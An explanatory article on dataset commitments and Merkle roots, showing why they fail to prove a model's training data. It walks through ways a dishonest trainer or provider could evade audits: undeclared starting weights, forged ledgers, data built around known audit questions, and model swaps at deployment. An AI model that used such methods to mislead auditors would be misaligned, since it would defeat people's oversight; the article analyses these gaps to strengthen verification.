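# Why a committed dataset does not bind what a model was actually trained on

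## What a dataset commitment fixes and what it leaves open

A dataset commitment is a short published fingerprint that fixes the exact contents of a dataset without revealing them. The developer who trains a machine-learning model (the trainer) may publish one to support a claim about the training data, such as that the model learned only from licensed text or that the data included no patient records. The verifier, who may be an auditor, regulator, data owner or customer, then has to judge the claim, usually without having seen the data or the training. The fingerprint can be very good evidence of what a file contains, but it does not establish that the model learned from that file and nothing else.

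### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a message of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single comma in the input gives a completely different output. *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency NIST, lists three tasks that a good hash function makes computationally infeasible: finding two inputs with the same hash (a collision), finding an input that produces a given hash, and finding a second input with the same hash as a given input. Collisions matter most for claims about training data because a dishonest trainer can choose both the clean dataset to show and the other one to swap in. NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits against collisions, which means finding one would take roughly 2^128 attempts. It rates the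 older SHA-1 below 80 bits and deprecated it in 2011. A fingerprint is therefore reliable only as long as its hash function remains secure. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms.

To make a commitment, the trainer publishes a value that they can later "open" by showing the message behind it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties that make a commitment secure. It is hiding if it reveals nothing about the message, and binding if nobody can open it to a different message. A plain hash binds well but hides poorly, because anyone who can guess the message can hash the guess and compare the result with the published value. The usual remedy is to hash the message together with a secret random number, called a nonce.

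A single hash of the whole dataset would serve as a binding commitment, but the trainer could prove that one document was in the dataset only by handing over all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, defines the version below. H is the hash function, ‖ joins strings end to end, and the dataset has four documents, A, B, C and D.

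```
leaf A = H(0 ‖ A)   leaf B = H(0 ‖ B)   leaf C = H(0 ‖ C)   leaf D = H(0 ‖ D)

node AB = H(1 ‖ leaf A ‖ leaf B)        node CD = H(1 ‖ leaf C ‖ leaf D)

root = H(1 ‖ node AB ‖ node CD)
```

The trainer publishes the root. If the owner of document C wants to know whether C is in the dataset, the trainer sends two hashes, leaf D and node AB, which form the membership path for C. The owner computes leaf C from the document, combines it with leaf D to get node CD, combines that with node AB, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C is in the tree, and the owner has read nothing of A, B or D. The owner does hold the hash of D, so if D is short and guessable, like a salary, its leaf needs a nonce too. Paths stay short as datasets grow. For a billion documents, the path has 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. With this simple tree, the trainer has no equally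 short way to prove that a document is absent.

Binding depends on the 0 and 1 in front of the hashed strings. Without them, the trainer could open the same root to a "dataset" of two items, the string leaf A ‖ leaf B and the string leaf C ‖ leaf D. Binding can also fail if the tree repeats the last node whenever a level has an odd number of nodes, as in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for pricing training data. The datasets A, B, C and A, B, C, C then have the same root, although a model that reads C twice learns something different. A verifier should therefore get the number of documents along with the root.

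The verifier should also ask what the leaves cover. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), on tampered training data for audio models, each leaf covers a sample's identifier, label and file hashes, so flipping one label changes the root. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds the source, the licence and a digest of the preprocessing. The training ledger that Xu and colleagues describe instead computes its root from document IDs. Unless those IDs are hashes of the contents, the trainer can change a document's text without changing the root.

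### What happens in a training run

For present purposes a model is a long list of numbers, its weights. A run begins from some starting weights, often random ones. A program called the data loader reads the dataset and feeds the run a small batch of examples, and the training software works out how to nudge each weight so that the model does a little better on that batch. One such update is a training step. A large run repeats this many thousands of times, saves a copy of the weights now and then (a checkpoint), and stops with the final weights. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a system for certifying training runs, write a single step as

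f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

where θ stands for the weights, d for the batch, and s for the optimizer state, the counters and running averages that the software carries from one step to the next. The data enter each step only through d, and the weights that come out of one step go into the next. Liu and Sharma want a verifier to be confident that a run contained "no undeclared updates". A Merkle root of the dataset has no updates in it at all, declared or otherwise, which is why they have the trainer record the steps as well.

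### What the root proves

Suppose the trainer published a root in March and opens it in September by handing over the documents. If the verifier rebuilds the tree and gets the same root, the verifier knows only that nobody has added, removed, edited or reordered a document since March. Even that depends on the verifier having the March root from a place where the trainer could not replace it. *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests an append-only log, such as the logs for website certificates. But Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can show different clients different contents, so they treat the log as a trusted third party. Before the trainer opens the root, the verifier cannot tell whether its 64 characters were computed from a dataset or typed at random.

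An opened root does not prove that the data are clean. A tree built over stolen records still has a valid root, and the commitment fixes whatever the trainer wrote in a leaf's licence field, whether or not it is true. The data can also be harmful by design. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, attacked schemes in which an auditor certifies a model without seeing it. Their attacker knows the audit questions in advance and builds the training data around them. A model honestly trained on those data scored above 99% on the audit set and below 30% on fresh samples of the same kind. The attack did not need to break any commitment, because the attacker had committed to the bad data.

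The root also does not prove that the trainer used the data, or used only that data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) formalizes the problem as one in which the weights came from a dataset D*, but the trainer reports another dataset, D. A root computed from D is a correct commitment to D, whatever D* was. Undeclared data, meaning anything in D* that is missing from D, does not affect the root. The trainer may even publish a root for a dataset and use none of it. In the pipeline of *Poisoned Acoustics*, the trainer compares the data with the root before loading them and aborts if they differ. This is a sensible defence against an outsider who tampers with the files, but a dishonest trainer can skip the comparison.

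Publishing the root before training limits how the committed file could have been chosen, but it does not show that the model was trained on that file. Balan and colleagues note that a commitment can show that a message does not depend on information that came out later, so a root that predates a test set shows that nobody fitted the committed data to that test. The attack by Luck and colleagues likewise works only if the model provider receives the audit data before committing. However, the trainer can still publish a root and then train on a different file. A root published after training does not bind the run either, and the trainer can pick a presentable file at that point.

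### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight w illustrates the gap. The weight starts at 0 and learns the average of the data. At step t, the run reads one number x and changes w to w + (x − w)/t, where the counter t is the optimizer state. The committed dataset consists of the numbers 2 and 4.

Step 1 reads 2 and moves the weight to 0 + (2 − 0)/1 = 2. Step 2 reads 4 and moves it to 2 + (4 − 2)/2 = 3, the average of the committed data. If the trainer then adds a third step that reads an undeclared 12, the weight becomes 3 + (12 − 3)/3 = 6.

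| | Committed data only | With the undeclared 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Published root | H(1 ‖ H(0 ‖ 2) ‖ H(0 ‖ 4)) | H(1 ‖ H(0 ‖ 2) ‖ H(0 ‖ 4)) |
| Numbers the run read | 2, 4 | 2, 4, 12 |
| Final weight | 3 | 6 |

In both cases, a verifier who opens the root finds 2 and 4, and the hashes match. Averaging the two numbers would expose the trainer, since the result is 3 rather than 6, but that means redoing the training. The root does help by preventing the trainer from claiming that the dataset was always 2 and 10 to explain the 6. Even a result of 3 would not prove that the trainer used the committed data, because training on 1 and 5 also gives 3.

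Redoing the training of a real model takes more than the data. Suppose the rule is now that each step moves the weight halfway towards the number it reads. Starting from 0, a run that reads 2 and then 4 ends at 2.5, while a run that reads 4 and then 2 ends at 2. Starting from 12, a run that reads 2 and then 4 ends at 5.5. After the start, all three runs used only the committed dataset. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that someone else carries out, the model owner therefore commits to the initial model as well as the dataset, and specifies the random seeds, the data order, the learning-rate schedule (how far each step moves the weights), the numerical precision and the number of steps. Doing this before the run is useful here because it gives a later check something fixed to compare the steps with. The starting weights are especially suspect. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*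 (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would hold training data, points out that a developer could train on a private dataset first and on the trust's data afterwards.

### Three missing links

Three links are missing between the published root and the model a customer uses: from the dataset to the training run, from the run to the weights, and from the weights to the model in use.

To link the dataset to the run, the trainer has to show that every batch came from the committed data. Filtering and conversion complicate this, since the root may cover raw documents while the run reads a selected and reformatted version of them. Balan and colleagues count these steps among the main gaps in existing tools. Even a system designed to prove the link can leave part of it unproven. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) describes a hypothetical bank that suspects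 a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. The company commits to its training data and, after training, must prove that it computed each step correctly on that data. The auditor also checks every training sample against the records that the bank has authorized. But the training proof relies on commitments to the columns of the data table, while the authorization check relies on commitments to its rows, and the protocol assumes without proof that both contain the same data. Sharma calls proving that they match the highest priority for further work.

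Linking the run to the weights requires that the recorded steps produced these weights, with no step missing from the record and no edits to the weights afterwards. Xu and colleagues write that the Merkle root "cryptographically binds the trainer to the exact dataset used". The word "used" is too strong, even with the ledger they add. For each batch, the ledger lists the documents and a commitment to the weights after the step. Hashes chain the entries together, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. But a trainer can write false entries from the beginning. For the one-weight model, a ledger that records a step on 2, a step on 4 and a final weight of 6 has an intact chain and the right dataset root. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not verify whether the trainer carried out the training correctly.

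The last link is between the audited model and the deployed one. The trainer of the one-weight model could show an auditor the weight 3 and serve customers the weight 6. Balan and colleagues observe that even a valid proof of training shows a customer only that a properly trained model exists somewhere. In the standard solution, described by Luck and colleagues, the provider publishes a commitment to the model at the time of the audit and proves with each answer that the committed model produced it.

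Replay, zero-knowledge proofs, trusted execution environments (TEEs) and custody can each supply some of what is missing. In replay, the verifier runs recorded steps again. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A TEE is a hardware-protected part of a processor that keeps the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. In custody, a party other than the trainer holds the data, the machines or the logs.

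## Stating the claim and finding where other data can enter

A trainer who tells a verifier "we trained this model on D", where D is the committed dataset, may mean that the trainer used all of D (the inclusion claim) or that the trainer used nothing outside D (the exclusivity claim). Neither claim implies the other. In the one-weight model, where D contains 2 and 4, a run that reads 2, 4 and 12 satisfies only the inclusion claim, while a run that reads just the 2 satisfies only the exclusivity claim.

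Different verifiers need different claims. A data owner who earns a fee whenever a developer trains a model on their archive needs the inclusion claim, and so does a regulator who requires certain safety examples in training. The public data trust in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* needs the exclusivity claim because it wants to confirm that developers who take its data use no other data.

Exclusivity is harder to check than inclusion because it concerns data that the verifier has never seen. To test inclusion, a verifier can pick a document from D and look for traces of it in the model, but it doesn't know which undeclared documents to look for. A narrower claim than exclusivity is that the trainer did not use one particular document. Liu and Sharma designed their training records to let a verifier check this for any sample it can name. That may be all that the document's owner wants, but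 no number of these checks can establish exclusivity unless the verifier also knows that the record lists all the data used in the run.

### The claim as a formula

The exclusivity claim becomes checkable once the trainer states it as a computation:

```
final weights  = Train(starting weights, D, program, seed)
weights in use = final weights
```

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* aims to prove almost exactly the first line, namely that a released model came from public starting weights under a declared program and a dataset commitment. The second line connects that result to the model a customer uses.

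The program is everything that determines how data turn into weight updates. The published task in *OVIG* includes the optimizer, the loss function (the score that training is meant to lower), the batch size, the preprocessing and the stopping rule. The seed fixes the random choices, most importantly the order of the data.

"Starting weights" is shorthand for the whole starting state, including the optimizer state, and Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has both. The averaging rule of the one-weight model shows why the optimizer state matters. Suppose the weight starts at 12, left over from an undeclared number. If the counter starts at 1, the first step replaces the 12 with the first number read. If the counter starts at 2, reading 2 moves the weight to 12 + (2 − 12)/2 = 7, and reading 4 then moves it to 7 + (4 − 7)/3 = 6, which is the average of 12, 2 and 4.

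With hashes filled in, the claim might read: "Running the program with hash B and seed 1234 on the dataset with Merkle root C, starting from the weights with hash A, produces the weights with hash E. The model at this address uses the weights with hash E." A trainer can commit to most of this by publishing a single value. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design for checking very large training runs, with a first deployable version expected to take about three years. In this design, the trainer hashes together the Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights, and the hash of a specification that contains the program's settings and the seed.

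The formula covers exclusivity. Whether it also covers inclusion depends on the program, which might skip half of D or give some documents zero weight. A verifier who cares about inclusion has to examine how the program picks and weights its batches.

### Where undeclared data can enter

An honest run of the one-weight model on 2 and 4 ends at 3. There are several ways to end at 6 instead, and each has a counterpart in real training.

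| How other data enter | How the one-weight model reaches 6 | What fails in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | Start at 12 with the counter at 2, then read 2 and 4 | The starting weights are not what the trainer declared |
| An extra batch | Read 2, 12 and 4 | One step uses data outside D |
| An altered batch | Read 2 and then 10 instead of 4 | One step uses data outside D |
| Later training | Read 2 and 4, then 12 | The final weights are not the output of Train |
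| Another model's output | Commit to 6 and 6, both written by a model that learned from 2, 4 and 12 | Nothing, because D carries the influence |
| Data inside the program | Read 2 and 4, then add 3 | Nothing, because the program carries the influence |
| A swap at release | Certify 3 and serve 6 | The weights in use are not the final weights |

The easiest forgery uses the starting weights. As *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* points out, a trainer can train on anything and then declare the finished model to be the starting point. Less obviously, the trainer can pick starting weights that look random but are close to the model they want to reach. Statistical tests of randomness are too loose to rule this out, so it is safer to generate the weights from a public formula and an agreed seed, which leaves the trainer no choice.

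Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, so it cannot start from random weights. For a fine-tuned model, "only D" can mean at most "only D since the base model", because the base model's training data also shaped the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with pre-training, the long first phase on general data, partly because no model built on an unverifiable base model can be verified.

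During the run, the trainer can add undeclared examples to existing batches or insert whole new batches between the declared ones. Either way, the formula fails at the step where the batch differs from the one that D, the program and the seed determine. The seed matters because even the order of the data can affect what a model learns. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* describes attacks in which the trainer rearranges genuine examples so that the updates push the weights towards a chosen target. If the target is a model trained on other data, that data influences the weights even though every batch contains only declared examples.

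Even when the seed fixes the order, the trainer can let in a little outside information by trying many seeds and publishing the run that scores best on some undeclared test. The same work lets the trainer add a 32-bit number they choose to the seed, so they can run several experiments. If everything else is fixed, that choice can carry at most 32 bits of outside information into the model, the equivalent of four letters of text. Starting weights can hold billions of numbers, so a verifier should worry about them first.

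If an undeclared phase comes before the recorded run, the problem of the starting weights recurs, because the declared starting point is really a checkpoint from the middle of training. If it comes afterwards, the recorded steps do not produce the final weights. A trainer can also hide a phase in the middle by reporting the first part of one run and the last part of another as one continuous run. The extra phase can be short, since a small edit to the finished weights may be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* states that its checks cannot detect such small edits.

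Output from other models is the most awkward case because the formula can be true even when undeclared data influenced the new model. Suppose a trainer uses a model that learned from undeclared books to generate a million examples, commits to those examples, and trains a new model on only them. The dataset contains no page of the books, yet the new model may have learned a good deal from them. Labels produced by a model can pass on undeclared data in the same way, and a filter trained on other data shapes D by deciding which documents stay. In 2023, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* listed model-generated data among the threats to its proposed data trust, citing evidence that feedback from a model could improve on feedback from people alone. Whether such a model was trained "only on D" depends on the wording of the claim. A verifier acting for the books' publisher should ask which models produced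 any part of D and what those models had learned from.

Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because much of the data does not exist before the run. The model attempts a task many times, a fixed rule or a trained reward model scores the attempts, and training favours those with high scores. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this kind of training to a later extension, but they suggest that the trainer would commit to the random seeds behind the attempts so that a verifier could reproduce them. A fixed scoring rule, such as whether code passes its tests, would go into the specification. A reward model would need a commitment for its own training run, so the exclusivity claim for one model may depend on certificates for several others.

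Data can also enter through the training program. Balan and colleagues observe that proofs of training do not normally hide the training procedure, so a verifier could read the program and notice a line that adds 3. But trainers often regard the procedure as a trade secret, and in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the verifier sees only a hash of the specification. In a real program, the counterpart of "add 3" might be a loss function that pulls the weights towards a stored copy of another model.

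Their safeguard is to restrict the specification to a fixed list of operations: matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation and a few other standard ones. The checking program rejects anything else. None of the listed layer operations reads in a stored table of numbers, which leaves little room to smuggle in data. A scheme that accepts an arbitrary private program lacks this protection, so the verifier can rely on its exclusivity claim only as far as they trust whoever wrote the program.

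### Why every link has to hold

Suppose a verifier has confirmed the starting state, the program, the seed, every training step and the final weights. The result of step 1 depends only on the starting state and the first batch, which the program and the seed select from D. The result of each later step depends only on the result of the previous step and its own batch, also selected from D. The final weights therefore depend only on the starting state, D, the program and the seed. A document outside D can have influenced the model only by influencing one of those inputs beforehand.

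This lets the verifier ask where the starting weights came from, what D contains, what the program contains and who chose the seed, rather than consider everything that might have happened during months of computation. It does not prove that the model is free of unwanted data.

The argument requires every training step to be checked, because the trainer could use a single unchecked step in a run of a million to replace the weights with another model's, and the other 999,999 steps would still pass every test. Later steps on D may overwrite some of what the other model had learned, but there is no reason to expect them to erase it. Even with a flawless proof of every step, the model could have learned nearly everything from other data if the trainer was free to choose the starting weights. The customer could also be using a different model altogether.

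Practical checks often fall short of covering every step, and the verifier should know by how much. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues distinguish their goal, proving that each step of the run followed the specification, from what their current protocol proves, which is that a random sample of steps, layers and individual numbers did. The sample supports the full claim only up to the chance that it missed a violation. Rounding can also differ between machines, and a verifier who accepts small discrepancies for this reason leaves the trainer some room to change the weights within the tolerance.

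A missing link is not evidence of cheating, but the exclusivity claim then rests on the trainer's word.

### Checking the weights in use

If customers can download the model, they can check the second line of the formula themselves. The trainer publishes a hash of the certified final weights, and customers hash the downloaded file and compare the two hashes. The file has to match byte for byte, and saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, so the trainer should state the exact format.

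Liu and Sharma build a similar check into the training record. After each step, their system multiplies every weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix. They call the much smaller result a sketch, and the system records its hash. Anyone with a downloaded model can compute its sketch and look for the hash in the record, without the training data. They also tried to change the behaviour of a finished 100-million-parameter model without disturbing its sketch, and the check caught every attempt they report. Because a sketch keeps only part of the information in the weights, a plain hash of the final file is still useful.

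A customer who can reach a model only through an interface has nothing to hash. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling anyone, such as answering from a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers, or returning a cached answer to a similar request. If the provider does this only occasionally, customers cannot detect it from the output text. The smaller model matters most for the exclusivity claim because it has its own training history.

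Song keeps the standard solution, a commitment to the model and a proof with each answer, but has the provider commit to everything that shapes the answer. The commitment covers the weights exactly as deployed, their number format, the hidden instructions the provider adds to each request, and the rule for choosing each word. The hidden instructions matter because a provider could paste an undeclared document into them. This would not affect the weights, so the exclusivity claim would remain true, but the document's contents could still appear in the answers.

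A proof of this kind shows only that the committed model produced the answer. Wang (2026) states that *NanoZK*, another system for proving answers, does not address the verification of training. The verifier therefore also needs evidence that the commitment used for answers and the commitment at the end of the training record are to the same weights. If the two commitments use different constructions, comparing their published values will not show whether the weights match, so the provider has to prove the match separately.

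Proving times have fallen quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the older system zkLLM takes close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or about 0.39 seconds per token. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a 32-billion-parameter model, or roughly 0.02 seconds per token. Part of the gain comes from a faster processor, and unlike zkLLM, *Sable* does not yet hide the weights. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, again about 0.02 seconds per token. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports proving a coding assistant's run on a complete task in just under 100 seconds and checking the proof in 0.28 seconds.

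Song reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the computation, although the prototype still needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Sampling also weakens the guarantee, since at the default setting a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose this setting to catch wholesale substitutions, and notes that mixing two models within one answer means keeping both loaded. That is reasonable for a customer worried about being overcharged, but much less reassuring for one worried that the second model learned from stolen records. Lowering the threshold from half of the tokens to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

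Lighter checks take far less time but require more assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM at 388 seconds for one inference on a 7-billion-parameter model, while its own method committed to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds. That method relies on "separability" instead of the usual cryptographic assumptions. Separability is roughly the assumption that the internal values of different models differ enough to tell the models apart. *TensorCommitments* (2026), another lightweight scheme, added 0.97% to the provider's running time on a 13-billion-parameter model.

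Trusted hardware is the other inexpensive option. The provider runs the model inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, about which software it is running. In simulations, *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) kept 99% of normal throughput at an extra cost of $0.07 per query. But an ordinary attestation describes only the machine's state at launch. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, warn that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the machine-learning software can replace the weights after the hardware has measured them, or redirect requests to another model on the same machine. Their system monitors the program while it runs, so the evidence covers the answer as well as the launch. Monitoring multiplied the time per request by 1.07 for decision trees and 2.13 for small neural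 networks, and they give no figure for large language models.

### When a certificate stops applying

A certificate for the final weights applies to those exact numbers, and providers routinely change them. The most common change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and time. The compressed weights have a different hash, so the second line of the formula is false even if the provider did nothing wrong.

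The provider can fix this by publishing the compression program. If compression uses only the certified weights, a verifier who has them can rerun the program and check that the result matches the weights in use. A match shows that no new data entered during compression. Some methods, however, tune the compression on sample texts. Those texts affect the weights in use, so the provider must commit to them too. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is a new training run and needs a new certificate.

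Later fine-tuning also counts as a new run, with the old final weights as its starting weights:

```
new weights = Train(final weights, D2, program 2, seed 2)
```

If both runs have complete certificates, the verifier can join them, and the exclusivity claim then covers D and D2 together. If the second run has no certificate, the first shows only which data the model was trained on before fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning methods leave the base model unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. The certificate then has to identify both the base and the adapter, because the same adapter on a different base is a different model.

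The provider of an online service may update a model without changing its name, so an audit from March may not cover the weights in use in June. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of "dynamic systems" as an open problem, separate from the verification of training data. In Song's scheme, each update is a public event, so customers can at least see when the commitment changes. Customers who may later have to defend their use of an answer should keep the commitment that was in force when they received the answer.

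## What a bare commitment is worth as evidence

Suppose the trainer publishes a Merkle root and claims that the model learned only from the committed dataset D, but offers nothing more. The verifier cannot check any link between D and the weights, but can still ask how much more likely an honest trainer is to publish than a dishonest one. "Honest" here means only that the trainer's claim is true.

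### The likelihood ratio of a published root

The likelihood ratio is the probability that an honest trainer publishes a root, divided by the probability that a dishonest one does. The verifier multiplies the odds that the trainer is honest by this ratio. The numbers below are invented. The verifier starts with a 50% probability that the trainer is honest, or odds of 1 to 1.

| | Honest trainer publishes | Dishonest trainer publishes | Belief in honesty if there is a root | Belief in honesty if there is none |
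|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little fear of exposure | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Real fear of exposure | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 12.5% |

In the first row the ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises the verifier's belief only from 50% to 53%, because a dishonest trainer can hash a clean dataset as easily as an honest one. In the second row the ratio is 3 and belief rises to 75%, although the cryptography is the same. The last column only makes sense where honest trainers routinely publish a root, because a missing root means little where few of them do.

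The extra loss that publishing would bring is what moves a dishonest trainer from the first row to the second. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a root would win the trainer $20 million in contracts. Without the root, the trainer faces a 5% chance of exposure and a $200 million loss if exposed, which is an expected loss of $10 million. If the root and the claim attached to it doubled both the chance and the loss, the expected loss would rise to $40 million, an increase of $30 million for a gain of $20 million. If the root changed neither, the trainer would gain the $20 million with no added expected loss. The value of a bare root as evidence therefore depends on the chance and the cost of being caught, and a verifier should spend their time estimating those.

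### What the root adds to a later discovery

Suppose that a year after a model's release, a researcher gets it to reproduce a page of a novel. If the trainer never published a root, they can claim that the novel was in the dataset all along and add it to the list afterward. With a published root, the trainer has to show a committed document that contains the page, along with its membership path, so the researcher doesn't have to prove that the page is absent from D.

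If a model outputs text that is provably not in D, that contradicts the claim that it was trained only on D, provided the claim covers the whole history of the weights and not just fine-tuning. The claim is harder to contradict when D is large, because it excludes less. A crawl of half the web, for example, contains almost any famous passage.

The trainer may also have an innocent explanation, such as a committed book review that quotes the page or a committed forum post that copies it with small changes. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often this happens. They trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained again. The new model still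 completed about 40% of them, because near-copies and shorter overlapping fragments had survived the deletion and some passages, such as number sequences, were predictable. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

Before anyone calls a recovered passage a contradiction, someone has to search D for near-copies and fragments as well as exact matches. The trainer has a strong reason to do that search, and because of the root, they can explain the passage only with text that was in D on the day they committed.

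Liu and colleagues also built fine-tuning datasets that made a model complete a chosen text, even though the datasets shared no word sequence of any reasonable length with it. A dishonest trainer could commit to such a dataset, and the exclusivity claim would be true, but a search of D for the novel's sentences would find nothing.

### Recovering memorised text

Extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce training text, is the most persuasive way for an outsider to refute a claim about training data, because a long match is hard to explain by luck. The usual test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a known text and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

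Recent attempts to extract books from language models have had uneven results. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. How much a model had memorised varied widely by book and by model. The researchers recovered a near-perfect copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from just a few words. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract the same novel from four commercial models that they could reach only through an interface. They recovered 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Across the eleven copyrighted books they tried, though, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

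Extracting a text from a model is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but failing to extract it is almost no evidence that it wasn't. Extraction also works best on widely copied texts, which are not the ones many verifiers need to check. A famous novel appears all over the web, in whole or in part, so the training data may contain it many times. A hospital's patient records appear only once, if the trainer used them, so an auditor who fails to extract them learns very little about whether they were used.

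Weak extraction results can also mislead a court. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper criticises a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned models. Cooper wrote the note because plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the paper in lawsuits. The field's usual minimum for a match is about 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, but the paper counted matches of only five words, such as "two cups on the table". It also pooled 100 outputs for every excerpt, so it searched for matches in about 100 times as much text as each book contains. The prompts included detailed summaries of the excerpts, which can reveal the wording, and the paper reports no control experiments to show how many matches arise that way or by coincidence. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of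 words, are genuine. A verifier who receives an extraction result should ask for the length of the matches, the full prompts and the result of the same procedure on a text the model cannot have seen.

### Testing for membership

Membership inference tries to tell whether a text was in the training data without making the model reproduce it. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on, so the tester measures how well the model predicts the text and compares the score with a threshold. But models also assign high probability to some texts they weren't trained on.

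Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, of up to a billion parameters, to find out how well a membership inference test can work at best. They measured the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random outside text, where 0.5 is guessing. For models that read their data once, which is common in large runs, no model size reached 0.7. Repetition raised the score of a 44-million-parameter model from 0.620 after one pass over its data to 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

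We can learn little from an average like this about whether a single accusation is safe. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued for judging a test by how many training texts it catches while wrongly flagging almost no others, and found that most earlier tests did badly by that standard. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) extends this criticism to language models.

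Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, set their detection threshold so that it would falsely flag 1% of texts not used in training. At that threshold, their method detected 15.6% of the scientific papers in one model's pre-training data and 53.5% of the medical records in a fine-tuning set used for two passes of training.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem for an auditor who tests many papers. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 papers outside D, and the trainer secretly used 100 of them. At the rates for pre-training, the auditor flags about 16 of the 100 used papers and 99 of the 9,900 unused ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

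Testing a whole collection at once works much better. When a model had trained on half the papers in a collection, Niu and colleagues detected that it had used some of them about 75% of the time with 30 papers and essentially always with 100. They identified fewer than 10% of the specific papers it had used. The method suits the exclusivity claim well, since a publisher whose papers are all outside D can refute the claim without knowing which ones the trainer took. It needs a comparison set of similar papers that the trainer certainly did not use.

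*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the approach fails as proof because of that comparison set. The false alarm rate that a judge should care about is the chance that the test would flag this text if the trainer had left it out. Measuring it requires retraining the model without the text, and an outsider has neither the data nor the money to do that. Texts written after the model's release are certain to be unused, but they discuss later events, and the model may score them differently for that reason alone. An author's unpublished drafts are also a poor comparison, because the model may have learned about the published version from other sources. If J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list, a model that was never trained on the novels would still prefer it to the other names, because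 it was trained on reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia.

Opening the root removes part of this objection, because the verifier no longer has to guess what the model would have learned from if the accusation were false. Under the exclusivity claim, that is D. A verifier with access to D could train small reference models on it and see how they score the suspect text. This would still take a lot of compute, and small models are an imperfect guide to a large one.

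Membership tests have two other weaknesses. Rezaei and Liu (2022) showed in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests often flag unseen texts that closely resemble a training text, so training on a licensed paper in D could cause a test to flag a similar unlicensed paper that the trainer never used. The accused trainer can demonstrate this in front of a judge. Missed cases are just as easy to arrange, because a trainer who expects an audit can paraphrase texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original texts but changed the wording, and the performance of nine membership tests dropped sharply.

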